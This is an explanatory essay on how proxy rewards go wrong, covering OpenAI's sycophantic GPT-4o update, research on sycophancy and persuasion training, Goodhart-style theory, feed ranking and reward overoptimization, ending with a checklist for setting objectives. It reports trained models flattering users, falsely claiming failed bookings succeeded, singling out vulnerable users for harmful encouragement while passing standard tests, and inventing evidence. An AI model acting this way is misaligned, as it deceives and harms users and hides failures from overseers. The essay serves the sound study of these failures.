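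According to the post, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses each signal's weight, much as X chooses the weights in its ranking formula. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

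Made-up numbers show how a new signal can do this without dominating the total. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest answer: 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.9 − 0.6w

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once w, the weight on user ratings, exceeds one third. User ratings can decide the outcome with less than half the weight because the two answers differ more in their user ratings than in the main signal.

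The new model did well in OpenAI's tests before launch. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later said this decision was the wrong call.

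The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. If users enjoy flattery, a more flattering model does better on all three. The evaluation had the same weakness when researchers used Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the model.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. According to its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a better target but harder to measure.

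OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an early assessment, and neither post describes an experiment that removed only the user ratings. The cause of the flattery is therefore less well documented than the failure of the tests.

### Flattery before anyone votes

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, the stage in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, then learns from example answers, and finally goes through preference training.

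Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, the last of these stages. Across three tests of each model, the version trained on example answers scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the version after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In a test of how models treat people who ask for personal advice, SmolLM3's score rose from 41% to 77% after training on example answers, then fell to 74% after preference training.

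The result weakens the simple explanation, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. The chosen answers in the preference data also activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy more than the rejected answers did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model becomes more or less likely to agree depending on whether its reward favours agreement. OpenAI's update could therefore have increased sycophancy even if preference training often doesn't. Developers need to test for sycophancy after every training stage, including those that use no user feedback.

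### Finding the users who fall for it

Stronger training on user approval can teach a model worse habits than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. Llama 3 had already been through safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the settings.

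In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, but gave the others appropriate advice. An audit of 1,000 random conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users, so the average could look excellent even if the model failed nearly all of them. Standard tests for sycophancy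 and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The researchers' repairs had mixed results. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

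The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a model can find such people if they exist. The model still found the vulnerable users when their descriptions no longer marked them as gullible. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Winning an audience

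El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The prompts told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems. The table shows results for the more successful of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. An untrained copy would win 50% of the contests.

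| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
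| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about 32 more out of 1,024. The increase is real but less dramatic than it sounds as a percentage. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches. The abstract pairs that increase with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but the gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

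After training, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception. The gains in popularity seem real, since people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The results are fairly consistent in direction, but the study is weak evidence about the size of the harm.

A later experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. Small models played a prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each model got a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to spot. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much three rounds of argument changed a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Over 100 training steps against a stubborn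 juror, the average change for the smaller of the two main models rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. So the reward didn't require lying, but a given change in belief received the same reward whether the prosecutor had argued well or made something up. Trained models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked, so some may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. One weakness of the study is that the same language model played the juror and counted the fabrications.

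The researchers got the best compromise between persuasion and honesty when they told the model which methods were acceptable, trained it on a few clean examples, and also deducted points for dishonest methods. Training it to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

Such training doesn't always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training on business outcomes changed the rate of deception by 2 percentage points, which was not a clear effect. The training was shorter and the tasks were different, so the two results are compatible.

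### What the proxy leaves out

A reward for changing a juror's mind leaves out honesty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission is certain to cause harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, such as users' attention, so once these run out, more of one attribute means less of another.

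The main theorem needs these assumptions:

- The proxy stays the same, and it rises with every attribute it includes.
- The machine eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. This is typical when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, or costs more.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name. A feed with two attributes shows why. Let e be engagement and b the users' well-being, and let true utility be e + b. Suppose the resources limit well-being to at most 10 − e²/4, so each extra unit of engagement costs more well-being than the last. A feed that maximises only engagement then moves down this table:

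| Engagement (the proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | −6 | 2 |
| 20 | −90 | −70 |

Optimising the proxy, engagement, raises true utility until engagement reaches 2. At that point, a little more engagement removes as much well-being as it adds, and further increases lower true utility.

How bad the outcome gets depends on how far well-being can fall. If it can't go below 1, engagement stops at 6 and true utility ends at 7. If it can fall to −90, true utility ends at −70. The theorem therefore means that an incomplete proxy can cause any amount of harm if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, not that every incomplete proxy leads to disaster.

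One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes, but that is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to keep updating the proxy. In the example, the operator would reward engagement up to 2 and then start rewarding well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates of this kind can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between reviews. The operator must also remain able to change the target.

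The theorem applies most directly to systems that have no easy improvements left, but real feeds often still have some. For example, removing the points for angry reactions improved Facebook's feed without measurably reducing activity.

### When people don't want what they choose

The feed in the example at least measured something that users valued. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) asks what engagement shows if people often choose things they don't want. Its example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right decision.

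In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post, the impulsive self acts first and moves on to the next post with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, and after any post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives:

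expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts that the considered self wants to see. The second covers the posts that the user goes on looking at afterwards, which bring no value and still take time. If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self stops opening the app. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results are:

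| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from five posts to six, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. An experiment that measures only session length would give the same result for both. If a platform keeps making its feed more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. In this example, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

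Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more valuable. The model assumes that users can judge whether opening the app is worth it overall. People who misjudge that would keep coming back to a feed that makes them worse off, so we can't rely on users quitting as a sign that a feed is harming them.

Facebook's long test of a feed with weaker limits on clickbait fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Activity rose at first but eventually fell, though the test can't show that regret was the reason. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to benefit its users, so the failure they describe can occur without a conflict between profit and well-being. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up may be a risky reward for a chat assistant, since someone may enjoy flattery in the moment and still prefer an assistant that doesn't flatter.

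### After the peak

The rise and fall of true utility in the two-attribute example resembles what Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, when they tuned language models against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. They described the result as a function of the distance between the tuned model and the original. Their measure of distance was KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their answers diverge. For reinforcement learning, the formula is:

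judge's score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and the score is the gain over the original model. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero at log d = α/β. At that point, d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell when the gain has peaked.

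Larger tuned models performed better overall, but they peaked at about the same distance from the original model as smaller ones. Penalising the model for moving away from the original did not measurably improve the judge's score at a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that no clean formula describes how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

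The experiment used a model in place of human judges and is now four years old, but later work found the same pattern in other settings. Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the problem also occurs when developers leave the model unchanged and pick the highest-scoring of several answers.

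True quality does not always follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research by Khalaf and others which found that, depending on the conditions, true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the best answer first, so selecting on it does no harm.

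Proxies sometimes fail for mundane reasons. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a model trained to write like a lawyer, as measured by citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it stopped giving answers in the required form. The answer was supposed to come last, but the proxy rewarded length, so the model filled the available space before reaching it. Of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, it got 66% right.

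A correctness check that ran during training missed the collapse. It gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one, so a model that guesses and one that never answers both average about zero. On the test questions, this score would have fallen only from about 0.10 to 0.03 while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Reading a few answers would have revealed the problem at once.

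### Are feeds misaligned AI?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration that a gap between what people specify and what they want causes harm. The case for this view is that feeds are real products with huge numbers of users, and the software met the target engineers gave it but also produced results they had not wanted. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines the problem in a way that would cover feeds. Under this definition, a machine has no values except the objective people program, so its interests can conflict with theirs simply because nobody can specify an objective completely.

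A sceptic could reply that a feed's ranking model is a narrow predictor that does not plan or write posts, and that people choose how much weight each of its predictions gets. Much of the damage came from publishers and politicians who adapted to the ranking formula, so the failure may have more to do with badly designed incentives for people than with AI.

The sceptic could also ask whose goals the feed is misaligned with. If a company keeps harmful posts for the revenue, its interests conflict with the public's, and a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't resolve that conflict. Anyone who cites feeds as misaligned AI therefore needs to say whose goal the system failed to serve. The examples are stronger when the operator also lost out or gained nothing, as with the extra points for angry reactions.

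A proxy metric can evidently fail even in a system as narrow as a feed, since a formula that counted any five-word comment as meaningful was enough to reward insults. Capability affects how many ways a system can raise its score. A ranking model can only choose among posts people have already written, whereas the model that Williams and colleagues trained invented lies and found the users who would reward them. It is reasonable to expect more capable systems to find more such methods, but those experiments used small models and simulated people, so they can't show how far this goes.

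The analogy is weakest on whether people can correct the system. Facebook could set the weight of an angry reaction to zero, and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. The obstacles were slow measurement and reluctant managers, not interference from the software. Part of the concern about capable agents is that they might interfere with attempts to correct them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on agents not doing this, and feeds provide no evidence about whether they would.

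Feeds are therefore good evidence about what goes wrong when people choose a target, though we can learn little from them about how an agent that can plan would pursue one. They are still useful to developers of such agents, who also have to choose targets.

### A checklist for setting an objective

1. **Write down the goal, and whose goal it is, before choosing a number.** Facebook's metric of meaningful social interactions served two goals at once, so success at one could hide failure at the other.
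2. **List what the proxy leaves out, especially anything that competes with it.** In the Old Bailey experiment, a reward for persuasion alone led to invented evidence. Penalties for dishonest methods were part of the best remedy.
3. **Collect ordinary cases where the proxy and the goal disagree.** Friendly swearing and polite abuse revealed what Perspective had learned, and angry replies do the same for a feed that counts replies as interest.
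4. **Judge the result with a measure that training didn't use.** OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on user approval and then relied on user approval to decide whether to launch it.
5. **Read the highest-scoring outputs, and check small groups separately.** The legal model's missing answers were obvious to a reader. Harm to 2% of users was invisible in standard tests.
6. **Keep measuring after people have had time to regret and adapt.** Facebook's clickbait test gave opposite results after one month and after two years, and publishers needed only months to learn what the 2018 formula rewarded.
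7. **Decide in advance what would stop a launch, and who can stop it.** OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off but had no agreed way to block the update. At Meta, according to Matt Motyl, safety staff needed the agreement of the teams whose numbers their features might lower.
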